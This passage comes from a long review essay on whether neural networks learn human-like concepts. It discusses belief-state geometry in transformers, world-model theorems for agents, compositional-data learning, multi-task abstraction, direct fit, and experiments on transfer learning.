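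*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers form such belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. Its main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner, and an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal there. Shai and colleagues recorded 64 activation values in the last layer of the trained transformer and looked for the two-dimensional projection of them that best matched the ideal beliefs. The projection showed the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training, and a fit based on 20% of the data also worked on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so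 the method had not simply imposed the pattern.

The Mess3 result alone could be a side effect of predicting the next symbol, because different beliefs in that process also give different odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, which produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between these states inside the transformer closely matched the ideal distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The odds of the next symbol accounted for the distances much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol.

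The researchers found all of them only by combining the activity of all the layers, though. The last layer had lost many, which fits the theory, since that layer only has to produce the odds of the next symbol. A search of one layer can therefore miss information that the network has elsewhere.

For recurrent networks, Shai and colleagues cite Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory as proof that an optimal next-symbol predictor must retain everything relevant to the whole future. For transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols, they offer the same idea only as a hypothesis that their results support. The processes they studied had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For real language, a network would have to compress the full set of beliefs to fit it in. They did not test whether the transformer used the belief states to make its predictions.

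*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to combine information from earlier symbols, changes the ideal pattern of belief updating. The geometry inside a network therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. An observer could keep one joint belief about the whole system or a separate belief about each agent. If both agents have three hidden states and one of them has three possible actions, the joint belief can take up to 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need at most 10. The transformers represented the two separate beliefs in different parts of their activity, with a fit of at least 0.992 for each.

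Ehrlich and colleagues also tested directly whether the network uses the beliefs it encodes. They replaced the activity that encoded one agent's belief with activity from a different sequence and left the rest unchanged. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the substituted belief would predict. In Freiesleben's terms, these parts of the activity had a functional role as well as coactivation. The same method could not effectively steer some other processes.

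The separate beliefs are closer to concepts than a single joint state would be, because the network can change one without changing the other, much as Camp's dog can combine individuals and roles. The transformers learned these separate beliefs, which are more compact than a joint state. Accurate prediction alone did not require this, since a joint state would support the same predictions.

### Agents with many goals

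Another argument for necessity comes from research on agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

The proof treats the agent as a black box and recovers the estimates from its choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with unknown probability P. The agent must pull the lever 100 times, but first it presses one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance, so as we raise k from 0 to 100, it will switch from blue to red at some point. If it switches at around k = 30, P must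 be about 0.3.

The theorem needs an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent and reachable from one another. There must be at least two actions, and the effects of actions must not change over time. The agent must achieve every goal made up of at most n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is then at most

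√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is one half and the agent reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of P is off by at most about 0.075. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer. For rare transitions, however, even a small error can be many times larger than the probability being estimated. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but its average performance was good and the method still recovered a fairly accurate model.

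The first theorem depends on long-range goals. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent can be optimal for goals it must achieve with its next action, even though its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. The first theorem applies even less to an image classifier, which has one task and takes no sequence of actions. It also adds little for a network that predicts the next state of such an environment, because the network's outputs already are the transition probabilities. The first theorem therefore supports a claim about versatile agents, but gives no reason to think that every good predictor contains a world model.

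Even an agent "contains" a world model here only in the sense that the model can be recovered from its policy, the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. A gigantic table of correct actions would also contain a world model in this sense, although no part of the table would stand for the hatch. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan. And since the agent is given the true states of the environment, the theorem does not address whether it would have formed concepts for them from raw data.

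According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that includes what causes what. This is a stronger requirement. If a lamp and a meter in a room always change together, an agent pursuing goals there only has to know that they do. But if somebody cuts the wire between them, it matters which one drives the other. Under both theorems, the more situations an agent has to handle, the more its behaviour must reflect about the world.

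People have often cited Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always takes the same action would fit that description, but few people would call it a model of the system.

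### Equal function, unequal insides

Networks A and B differed on inputs below −1, so wider testing could in principle tell them apart. Other networks give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. Suppose a network calculates the price of a group's tickets at £3 per adult and £1 per child. One version has an intermediate unit for the number of adults and another for the number of children. It triples the number of adults and adds the number of children. A second version has one unit for the total number of people and another for the surplus of adults over children. It doubles the total and adds the surplus. For two adults and one child, the first version triples 2 and adds 1, and the second doubles 3 and adds 1, so both give £7.

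Infinitely many other versions of the network give the same prices. In any network whose layers only add and multiply by weights, we can mix the intermediate quantities in any reversible way and have the next layer undo the mixing. People have no word for most of these mixtures, such as 0.7 times the number of adults minus 2.3 times the number of children. A network could also calculate the price directly in one unit. We could not then recover the number of adults from that unit, because one adult adds as much to the price as three children.

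The same thing happens in transformers. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand in 2024. It perfectly predicts the process with two random bits and a comparison, but its belief states do not appear in the simple linear form that the trained networks had. The task therefore does not require that form, though training tends to produce it. Vafa and colleagues connect such cases with the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for quite different models predicting about equally well.

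### Effective classifiers without the concept

Achille and Soatto ask which concepts a network can represent at all. They define a concept by the set of all its possible cases, which is usually infinite, whereas the definition used so far is about an internal representation. They call a concept trivial if its cases form a finite number of connected regions without holes, each of which could shrink to a point. "Between 3 and 5" is trivial, but "even number" is not, because the even numbers alternate endlessly with the odd ones and so form infinitely many separate regions.

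Standard feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers without looping back, can provably represent only trivial concepts. For example, if a network is built from units like max(z, 0) and its input is a single number, its output is a line made of finitely many straight pieces. That line can cross the threshold between "even" and "odd" only finitely many times, so after the last crossing the network gives the same answer for every larger number. A recurrent network can avoid this by counting down from the number to zero and switching between "even" and "odd" at each step.

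The result is consistent with the universal approximation theorem, which covers only a bounded range. A large enough feed-forward network could classify all the numbers up to a million correctly and still do no better than chance beyond some point. It would predict very well on that range without having the concept people use, which counts against premise 2.

But "trivial" is a term from topology here, and a concept can be trivial in this sense and still be abstract and important. Pixels have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem gives no reason to think an image classifier cannot represent "dog". The result also depends on the form of the input. A network that received a number as a string of digits would only need to check the last one. Achille and Soatto acknowledge this, but they thought engineers would have to build it in by hand.

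### What prediction forces and what it leaves free

The strongest form of premise 2 is false for tasks with bounded inputs, because a vast network of special cases can predict as well as any other network. A weaker form holds for sequences. To keep predicting optimally from its internal state alone, a network must distinguish all pasts that imply different futures. This requirement comes from the process that produces the sequence, so it applies to every optimal predictor of that kind, human or artificial. It is the best theoretical reason to expect some overlap between what people and networks represent. The walker's position, for example, is both a predictive state and a familiar concept.

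Most human concepts, however, are not predictive states. Two novels that differ only in the heroine's name put a reader in different predictive states, because the name will come up again. "Heroine" is something many such states have in common. Shai and colleagues likewise note that one belief state can involve several features and one feature can appear in many belief states. The theory requires an optimal predictor to distinguish the two novels, but not to represent what they share. The predictor can also store the distinctions in any code and in any layer, and do anything with inputs that never occur.

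## Why limited data favours abstraction

A network with unlimited size and data could treat every case separately, but a real network learns from a tiny share of the inputs it may later receive. For the rest, it has to rely on regularities that link them to the inputs it learned from. This suggests a corrected version of premise 2: with limited data, a network can do well on a hard task only if its answers depend on internal states that each cover many different cases.

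The simplest regularity is that similar inputs have similar answers, and the network of triangular bumps uses only this. It is not enough when inputs vary in many independent ways. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only in proportion to P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the distance takes twice as many examples on a line, but 2⁵⁰ times as many, or about a million billion, in 50 dimensions. By one estimate, the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, vary in about 50 dimensions, and there are only about ten million of them. Networks learn to classify them anyway, so the task must have more structure than similarity between neighbours.

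### The argument from compression

Suppose buses leave a stop every 12 minutes from 6:00. A list of the first 50 departure times describes the past exactly but does not predict the 51st. The rule "every 12 minutes from 6:00" is much shorter and also predicts the 51st. According to the argument from compression, a shorter description of the data predicts new data better in general.

The reason is that there are few short descriptions. With k bits, or yes-or-no choices, we can write at most 2^k different rules. A rule that is wrong in 20% of cases has a chance of only 0.8^N of fitting N random examples by luck, and if there are few rules to choose from, probably none of the bad ones will be that lucky. Adding up these chances gives a guarantee. If we fix the format of the rules before looking at the data, then with 99% confidence, every rule of k bits that fits all N examples has an error rate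 of at most

(0.69k + 4.6) / N.

With 1,000 examples, the formula gives a maximum error rate of about 7% for a 100-bit rule. Listing 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes about 1,000 bits, and the maximum for a rule that long is about 70%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

Abstractions make rules shorter because one instruction covers many cases. But the guarantee covers rules that fit the data, and it doesn't show that a network will find a short one. Freiesleben notes that networks often have more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly and predict badly elsewhere. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers shuffled the labels of a large set of images. The network memorised nearly all the wrong labels and learned nothing that helped with new images. With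 the correct labels, the same network again fitted nearly all the training images, but it could also label new ones. It was large enough to memorise the labels in both cases, so its size did not force it to compress.

The argument must therefore also assume that training tends to find short or otherwise simple rules when the data allow them. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. Some indirect evidence supports it. Adding weights to a network that can already fit its training data perfectly sometimes makes it better on new data. Freiesleben reports a speculative explanation, that a larger network can more easily reach the simplest of the many functions that fit.

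Whether a rule is short also depends on the language used to describe it. For example, feed-forward networks have difficulty with "even number", though it is a short description in English. And the shortest rule that fits the data may be a shortcut, such as identifying a class by a background that always appears with it.

### A hierarchy of random rules

Cagnetta and colleagues designed a family of artificial tasks, the Random Hierarchy Model, that makes it possible to compare the number of examples a network needs with the number of possible inputs. The model imitates the way a picture consists of objects, objects of parts and parts of edges. In one version there are 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level and 8 variants of every symbol. A program generates an input in three steps:

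1. It picks one of the 8 pairs of top-level symbols that can stand for the class.
2. It replaces each of those two symbols with one of its 8 pairs of middle-level symbols, which makes four symbols.
3. It replaces each of those four with one of its 8 pairs of bottom-level symbols, which makes eight.

The network receives only the eight bottom-level symbols and must predict the class. Pairs are assigned to symbols at random beforehand, and no pair belongs to two symbols. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are interchangeable, so Cagnetta and colleagues call them synonyms.

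Generating an input takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among 8 options, so each class has 8⁷ = 2,097,152 inputs. The 8 classes together contain all 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible strings of eight symbols. At each level, a table giving the right symbol for each of the 64 possible pairs takes 64 × 3 = 192 bits. The rules for all three levels therefore take 576 bits, whereas a list of the class of every input would take about 50 million. By the guarantee above, a learner that could search all possible tables for a set that fits 4,096 examples would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

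Deep networks trained in the ordinary way need about that many. For n classes, m variants and L levels, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of examples needed is roughly

n × m^L,

which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, which means below 8.75% in this case. The formula held well across networks and tasks of different sizes, but it gives the scale of the data needed and no exact threshold.

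The formula follows from how a learner can identify synonyms. All the synonyms of a symbol occur equally often with any given class, because the program chooses among them at random. If a symbol is common in class 3, all eight of its pairs are common in class 3. A learner with enough examples can therefore identify synonyms from how often they occur with each class. For a given class and position, there are 8³ = 512 equally likely routes through the rules to one of 64 bottom-level pairs. That is 8 routes per pair on average, with random variation between pairs of about √8, or 35% of the average, and this variation is the signal the learner uses. In a sample of 4,096 inputs, a given pair appears in a given position with a given class about 8 times, so sampling also causes variation of about 35%. With many fewer examples, the sampling variation hides the signal.

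Cagnetta and colleagues then replaced pairs with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to the change between two unrelated inputs. Layers from the second upwards stopped distinguishing bottom-level synonyms, and those from the third upwards also stopped distinguishing middle-level ones. This happened at the same amount of training data as the fall in error on new inputs. The layers thus kept the symbol and discarded the variant, which is abstraction in the sense used here.

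The coincidence doesn't prove that the network needed the abstraction to generalise, but other experiments suggest that it did. Networks with only one layer between input and output needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. So did deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the inner layers do not learn new features.

One of the failures shows why the compression argument needs its extra premise. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that no pair was more common in one class than in another, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A short description still existed, because the tables of rules had not grown. But no single pair gave any hint of the class, so gradient descent had no way to improve step by step. The simplest such task is deciding whether a string contains an odd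 number of ones, which gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently even though a person can state the rule in a sentence.

It is unclear how closely real data resemble this model. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in 10 classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 variants per feature. The formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody has measured how many levels or variants photographs have.

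### Learning several tasks at once

Training a network on many tasks also favours abstraction, because one description of the input can serve all of them. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, call a representation abstract if a simple classifier trained on one part of it also works on another. For example, a classifier trained to tell red berries from blue ones using only round berries should also work on long ones.

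In one experiment, five numbers described each stimulus, comparable to colour and shape. One network scrambled these numbers into a complicated code in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. A classifier that learned from half of the stimuli in this code did badly on the other half. A second network then received the code and learned several yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the five-dimensional space in two with a random flat boundary. After training on one or two tasks, its last inner layer was still no good for new tasks. With 8 tasks, a classifier trained on half of the space was right more than 90% of the time on the other half. With 9 tasks, the original five numbers could even be read off in the untrained half with reasonable accuracy (r² above 0.8), although the network had been trained to give only yes-or-no answers.

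This happens because the right answers to many such tasks overlap. Ten tasks that depend on the same five numbers can share a representation with about five dimensions, which training strengthens. To test this, Johnston and Fusi created tasks by dividing the space of these numbers into a grid and randomly labelling each cell "yes" or "no". The answers to different grid tasks had little in common, and a network trained only on these tasks did not recover the five numbers. When the network learned 15 of the original tasks alongside 45 grid tasks, however, its representation remained strongly abstract, so only a minority of the tasks needed to share structure.

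Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) turned the finding into a theorem in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Suppose a network receives noisy measurements of a fruit's sweetness and firmness and has to give, for each of several boundaries, the probability that the fruit falls on one side. If an ideal network gives 84%, its best estimate of the fruit lies one standard error beyond that boundary. The distances from two boundaries that are not parallel then determine both sweetness and firmness. In general, the network needs at least as many suitable tasks as there are hidden quantities. It also needs some noise, because without noise every answer would be a plain yes or no, with no information about distance. The researchers found the predicted representations in recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers.

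The theorem supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because the estimate can be derived from the network's outputs alone, just as Richens and colleagues recovered world models from an agent's choices. The experiments are better evidence that trained networks organise their inner layers in this way.

Later work has asked how far the abstraction goes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure whether changing a circle to a square shifts a network's activity in the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction. An earlier proof had shown that networks reach a score of 1 if training finds the best possible weights. For a simplified network with two layers, Yang and colleagues derived the final score as

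(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab)),

where a is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and b is the same ratio for the answers the network has to give. If both are 0.25, the final score is 0.6. If the answers simply name the shape and the colour, b is 0 and the score is 1. A deep network that they trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes levelled off well below 1, and its score did not rise steadily along the way.

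The design of the network matters too. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with a layer whose units compete in groups recovers the categories behind its inputs exactly, apart from their order. The proof requires at least as many tasks as there are categories in total (seven for three shapes and four colours), though fewer were enough in simulations.

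### Direct fit

Hasson and colleagues doubt that networks, or brains, need to extract rules. They distinguish interpolation, which is predicting cases within the range of the training examples, from extrapolation to cases outside it. In their view, a large network trained on enough varied examples can interpolate so well that it rarely has to extrapolate. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without understanding the principles involved.

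In their main demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, with inputs between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed on inputs outside it, out to −15 and 15. They then trained the same kind of network on 30,000 points from an irregular curve that covered the whole range and followed no simple formula. This network predicted new points on the curve accurately. A model built on the sine formula would have failed, because the formula fit only part of the data.

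Hasson and colleagues' more realistic example is FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015. It learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people and could then recognise people who were not in the training set. They attribute this ability to the density and variety of the photographs. They expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if it has learned only from Western ones.

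FaceNet has abstractions, even though it may have no rule for faces. It turns the 145,200 numbers that make up a photograph into 128, and training pushes all pictures of the same person towards one location in that smaller space. The location is largely unaffected by lighting and angle. The repaired premise requires an internal state like this, which covers many different pictures and determines the answer. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a later defence of direct fit, likewise holds that with enough data, such representations will approximate the objects and scenes behind the images.

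The Random Hierarchy Model also shows why interpolation between raw inputs cannot always replace abstraction. Changing one of an input's eight symbols changes its class about 70% of the time, averaged over random rules. With 4,096 training examples, the one most similar to a new input usually differs from it in three symbols, so copying its class would work little better than guessing. Interpolation works only after the network has learned to treat synonyms alike, which is a form of abstraction.

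The remaining disagreement is about explicit rules and whether people can interpret what a network has learned. The sine experiment supports Hasson and colleagues on explicit rules, because the network could have learned a very short formula but did not. Hasson and colleagues accept that people can extract such rules and extrapolate from them, and say that how direct fit could produce this ability still needs to be explained.

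### Two explanations of language models

On the direct-fit view, a language model does well because it has seen so much text that most new requests fall among familiar ones. Hasson and colleagues discuss GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and learned from 8 million documents. They accept that such models may learn some grammatical rules, but regard these as a by-product of patterns in the text and deny that a network uses such rules to extrapolate.

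Defenders of the compression argument would reply that even a huge collection of text contains a negligible share of the possible sentences. A model that continues new sentences sensibly must use structure they share with old ones, and grammar and subject matter are obvious candidates. But people return to the same topics and phrases, so a new sentence may be closer to the training data than the number of possible sentences suggests. Abstraction and direct fit, in which a model interpolates between training examples, both predict success on ordinary text. Their predictions differ for requests that resemble nothing in the training data. Ilya Sutskever's remark in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people is more consistent with direct fit.

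Recent studies of models' internals suggest that they combine memorisation with abstraction. The language models that Beckmann and Queloz describe use both memorised passages and compact procedures. The small transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained relied on separate representations of the two agents, although accurate prediction did not require the separation. Models can therefore use structure that arises as a by-product of fitting to make predictions, at least on sequences from the same source as the training data.

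Yang and colleagues also examined Gemma 4, an openly available language model. The directions that represent a concept in different contexts were more alike before the network applied its nonlinear function than after, and simple classifiers transferred better to new contexts when the function was removed. So the model's concepts are partly shared across contexts. Pure memorisation does not easily explain this, but the simplest theories predict cleaner abstraction.

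### Abstractions fitted to data and learner

The repaired premise is much better supported than the original premise 2, but it does little to support premise 3. In the Random Hierarchy Model, chance determines which pairs are synonyms. The network learns groupings that no person has ever used, and it needs them to predict well. A person who learned the task from the same examples might form the same groupings, but only because the data contain them.

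The multi-task experiments recovered quantities such as colour and shape because the researchers had built the tasks around them. Johnston and Fusi expect that if the tasks depend on only three of the five quantities, the network will represent only those three abstractly. Even for those three, mixtures are as easy to read from the layer as the quantities themselves, as with the adults and children in the ticket example. Competing units can favour separate categories over such mixtures, but this preference comes from the network's design.

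A network is therefore more likely to form human concepts if its data and tasks reward the distinctions people make and its training can find those distinctions. Language models meet the first condition better than most networks because people wrote the text they are trained on. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different learners converge on the same abstractions. If so, other networks would form human concepts too, but this is a claim about the world that limits on data are not enough to establish.

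## What transfer learning shows

If a network has learned abstractions that hold beyond its training task, they should make related tasks easier to learn. Researchers can check this with transfer learning, reusing what a network learned on one task to learn another faster or better. Freiesleben counts the success of transfer learning as evidence that networks learn reliable and general concepts. But earlier training can also help a network for reasons unrelated to concepts, and experiments since 2014 have isolated some of them.

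### How researchers measure transfer

Suppose a clinic wants a network to detect an eye disease but has only 5,000 labelled photographs. Its researchers can first pretrain the network on a much larger collection, often a standard set of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They then replace the top layer, which scored those 1,000 classes, with a new one for the disease and continue training on the eye photographs, a stage called fine-tuning. They can also copy only the lower layers and start the others from random weights, or freeze the copied layers and train only the new ones. Freezing reduces the risk that a large network will fit chance details of a small set of examples.

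To measure the benefit of pretraining, the researchers also train a network of the same design from scratch (starting with random weights) on the same eye photographs. The pretrained network may end up more accurate, reach the same accuracy in fewer training steps or need fewer examples. The distinction matters because a network can learn faster without ending up more accurate.

### Freiesleben's inference

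Freiesleben's argument from transfer has three steps:

1. Features that a network learned on one task help it on other tasks, even when those tasks come with little data.
2. Spurious features, which are specific to the first data set, would not help on other tasks.
3. Therefore the network has not learned only spurious features. At least some of its features capture robust patterns that are useful across problems.

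He adds that the network might have learned only concepts that people do not use, even though its features transfer, and he looks to other methods for evidence that some of its concepts are ones people use.

If the premises hold, the network has some reusable structure. That structure need not be a concept, since many separate pieces of information could each help a little on the new task without any single internal state covering many cases. It need not be human-like either. The detector for knit texture, for example, would help a network learn to tell scarves from handbags.

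The second premise is also less secure than it seems, because two data sets can share the same accidental correlations. If boats nearly always appear on water in both, a water detector will help recognize boats in both. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes pretraining helps through the features the network learns. Pretraining changes every weight in a network, and some of those changes may make the network easier to train without encoding anything about the world.

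### General features in the early layers

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how well each layer's features transfer to another task. The researchers randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two tasks, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each task. They then copied the lowest layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for task B.

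The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The third did slightly worse, and copying four or more layers lowered accuracy further. This was partly because higher layers are specific to task A, but a control experiment revealed a second cause. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on task B itself. Accuracy fell here too, particularly when they cut the network at the fourth or fifth layer, even though the copied features were the right ones for the task. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, and the new upper layers could not relearn the arrangement. This effect accounted for most of the loss in layers three to five. In layers six and seven, the main cause was that the features were specific to task A.

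When all the layers could keep learning, the transferred networks outperformed a network trained only on task B by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from task A. Longer training did not explain the gain, because networks trained twice on task B did not improve in the same way. Features transferred less well when one task contained man-made objects and the other contained natural ones.

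Freiesleben's inference depends on results of this kind. However, the most general features were also the simplest. In nearly every network trained on photographs, the first layer contains blobs of colour and Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. These features appear whether the network learned to name objects or just to model the images. They are useful for almost any picture, so we can infer little from their transfer about whether a network has concepts such as "wheel" or "dog".

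### Benefits without features

In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues studied the clinic's problem with real data. Their main task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A network's score was the chance that it ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 50%. With all of their roughly 250,000 training images, pretraining on ImageNet raised the score of ResNet-50, a large standard network, only from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network about a twentieth of the size scored 95.8% with or without pretraining.

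Pretraining helped more when data were scarce. With 5,000 images, it raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But two smaller networks trained from scratch reached 93.6%, and pretraining raised their scores by at most 0.3 points. Raghu and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit arose because ResNet-50 was too large for the task.

They then tested whether the benefit depended on features. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained weights. This preserves the scale of the weights but destroys every feature. Networks that started from these weights learned considerably faster than networks that started from ordinary random weights. With 10,000 images, networks scored 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled random weights and 94.8% from the pretrained weights. Scale alone provided about three quarters of the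 gain from pretraining.

Some features did matter, mainly those in the lowest layers. Copying just the first layer sped up training the most, and Gabor filters generated from a formula worked as well in that layer as the pretrained ones. One of the smaller networks did not need even these filters. It did not develop them when trained from scratch, and training erased some of them when it started with them, yet its scores were almost identical (95.7% and 95.8%).

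In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) gave a related explanation, attributing much of the benefit of pretraining to steadier gradients, the rates of change that gradient descent follows. They also found that transfer depends on how similar the two tasks are in both inputs and labels, which scale alone would not explain.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) separated the benefit of reusing features from other benefits of transfer. They cut each picture in the second task into square blocks and shuffled the blocks at random. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, while one-pixel blocks preserve only the pixel values. Features learned from normal photographs should be useless for pictures scrambled that finely, so any remaining benefit must come from something else.

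On photographs and clip art, the pretrained networks' advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, which suggests that much of it had come from visual features. On simple line drawings, it did not shrink steadily. The advantage in speed remained after scrambling on all of these data sets. Pretrained networks learned at roughly the same rate as before, while networks that started from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to low-level statistics, such as how often each brightness level occurs.

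Their comparison on chest X-rays is also relevant to whether networks *must* learn particular features. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had very similar features in an early layer (0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical), while two trained from scratch had almost nothing in common there (0.01). Pretraining had clearly passed its features on, yet it improved accuracy on the five diagnoses by only 1 to 3 percentage points over training from scratch.

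### Pretraining on random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) ran an extreme version of the experiment. They trained a network to reproduce randomly chosen labels for 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, so the first task had no right answers, and then trained it on 25,000 different pictures. In many of their settings, the network learned the second set faster than one that started from scratch, even when they first shrank its weights back to their original scale.

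The network had learned how the pictures vary. It could not have learned what a dog is from the random labels, because they had no connection with the pictures. Small patches of a photograph vary much more in some ways than in others, and during training the first layer's weights come to favour some of these patterns of variation. Maennel and colleagues proved that this happens in an idealised case and observed it in real networks, with both random and correct labels.

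The researchers also produced the benefit without the first task, by calculating a small network's starting weights directly from the statistics of the pictures. After 100 steps of training on correct labels, the network classified 40% of new pictures correctly, compared with 31% for a network that started with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%.

Pretraining on random labels did not always help. With different starting weights and a different number of random classes, the network learned the second task more slowly. Many units in its upper layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new pictures. Maennel and colleagues show two examples in which the second task used correct labels. The pretrained network learned faster than one trained from scratch in one example and more slowly in the other, but its final accuracy on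 new pictures was lower in both.

These results show that a faster start on a second task is weak evidence that a network has learned concepts. The network learns something real and general about images, but it is only a summary of how neighbouring pixels vary together.

### Music, code and nonsense

Language allows a more demanding test, because researchers can choose a first task that shares no words or subject matter with the second. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained recurrent networks on various kinds of sequence. They then froze the part of each network that connects one symbol to the next and tested the networks on Spanish. Only the tables that convert between words and internal numbers could adapt to Spanish, so any ability to relate the words in a text to each other had to come from the first task.

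They measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the network's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, each as common as in Spanish | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
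| Java program code | 139 |

The brackets were pairs of matching symbols in which each pair closes before the one around it, as in "([])". Papadimitriou and Jurafsky included them to test whether music and code had helped because of their nesting, which many linguists consider central to human language. Nesting was sufficient but not necessary, because symbols whose pairs could cross freely helped just as much. The networks seem to have benefited from learning that a symbol can depend on a particular earlier one.

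However, the researchers took the distances between partners in the crossing pairs from the distances between related words in Spanish sentences, so the network could have learned how far back to look. The distances in the piano music did not come from Spanish, and the music had only 310 different symbols and a quarter as much data as the random words.

Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, went further and removed nearly all structure from the text itself. They made up 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aab", and strung them together at random. A transformer practised simple operations on this text, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contained a certain keyword, and then learned to summarise real documents. The researchers scored its summaries by how many words they shared with reference summaries.

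On 10,000 news articles, a network trained from scratch scored 9.9, and one pretrained on nonsense scored 35.2. T5, the standard version of the same network, had learned from a vast amount of real text and scored 39.4. When Wikipedia text replaced the nonsense in the same exercises, the score was 34.1, so real language provided no additional benefit in this case.

Two further results suggest that the network had mainly learned to copy. When Krishna and colleagues changed two exercises so that they no longer required copying, the score on the news articles fell to about that of a network trained from scratch. In an older type of network with a built-in mechanism for copying words, pretraining on the nonsense raised the score only from 29.7 to 29.8. Copying is useful in news summaries because they repeat much of the article, and a network can copy a sentence without having a concept of anything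 in it.

### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested which artificial data help a language model most. They trained transformers briefly on artificial sequences and then on English text from the web. They expected the most helpful sequences to contain dependencies like those of human language and to follow a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer sequences than it has seen.

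They compared four artificial languages. One had nested brackets of a single type, as in "((()))", and another had nested brackets of many types. The third also had many types but let them cross, as in "([{])}". The fourth repeated a string, as in "123123". Crossing brackets met both expectations and worked best. Nested brackets of many types also helped, while repeated strings made the model worse at predicting English.

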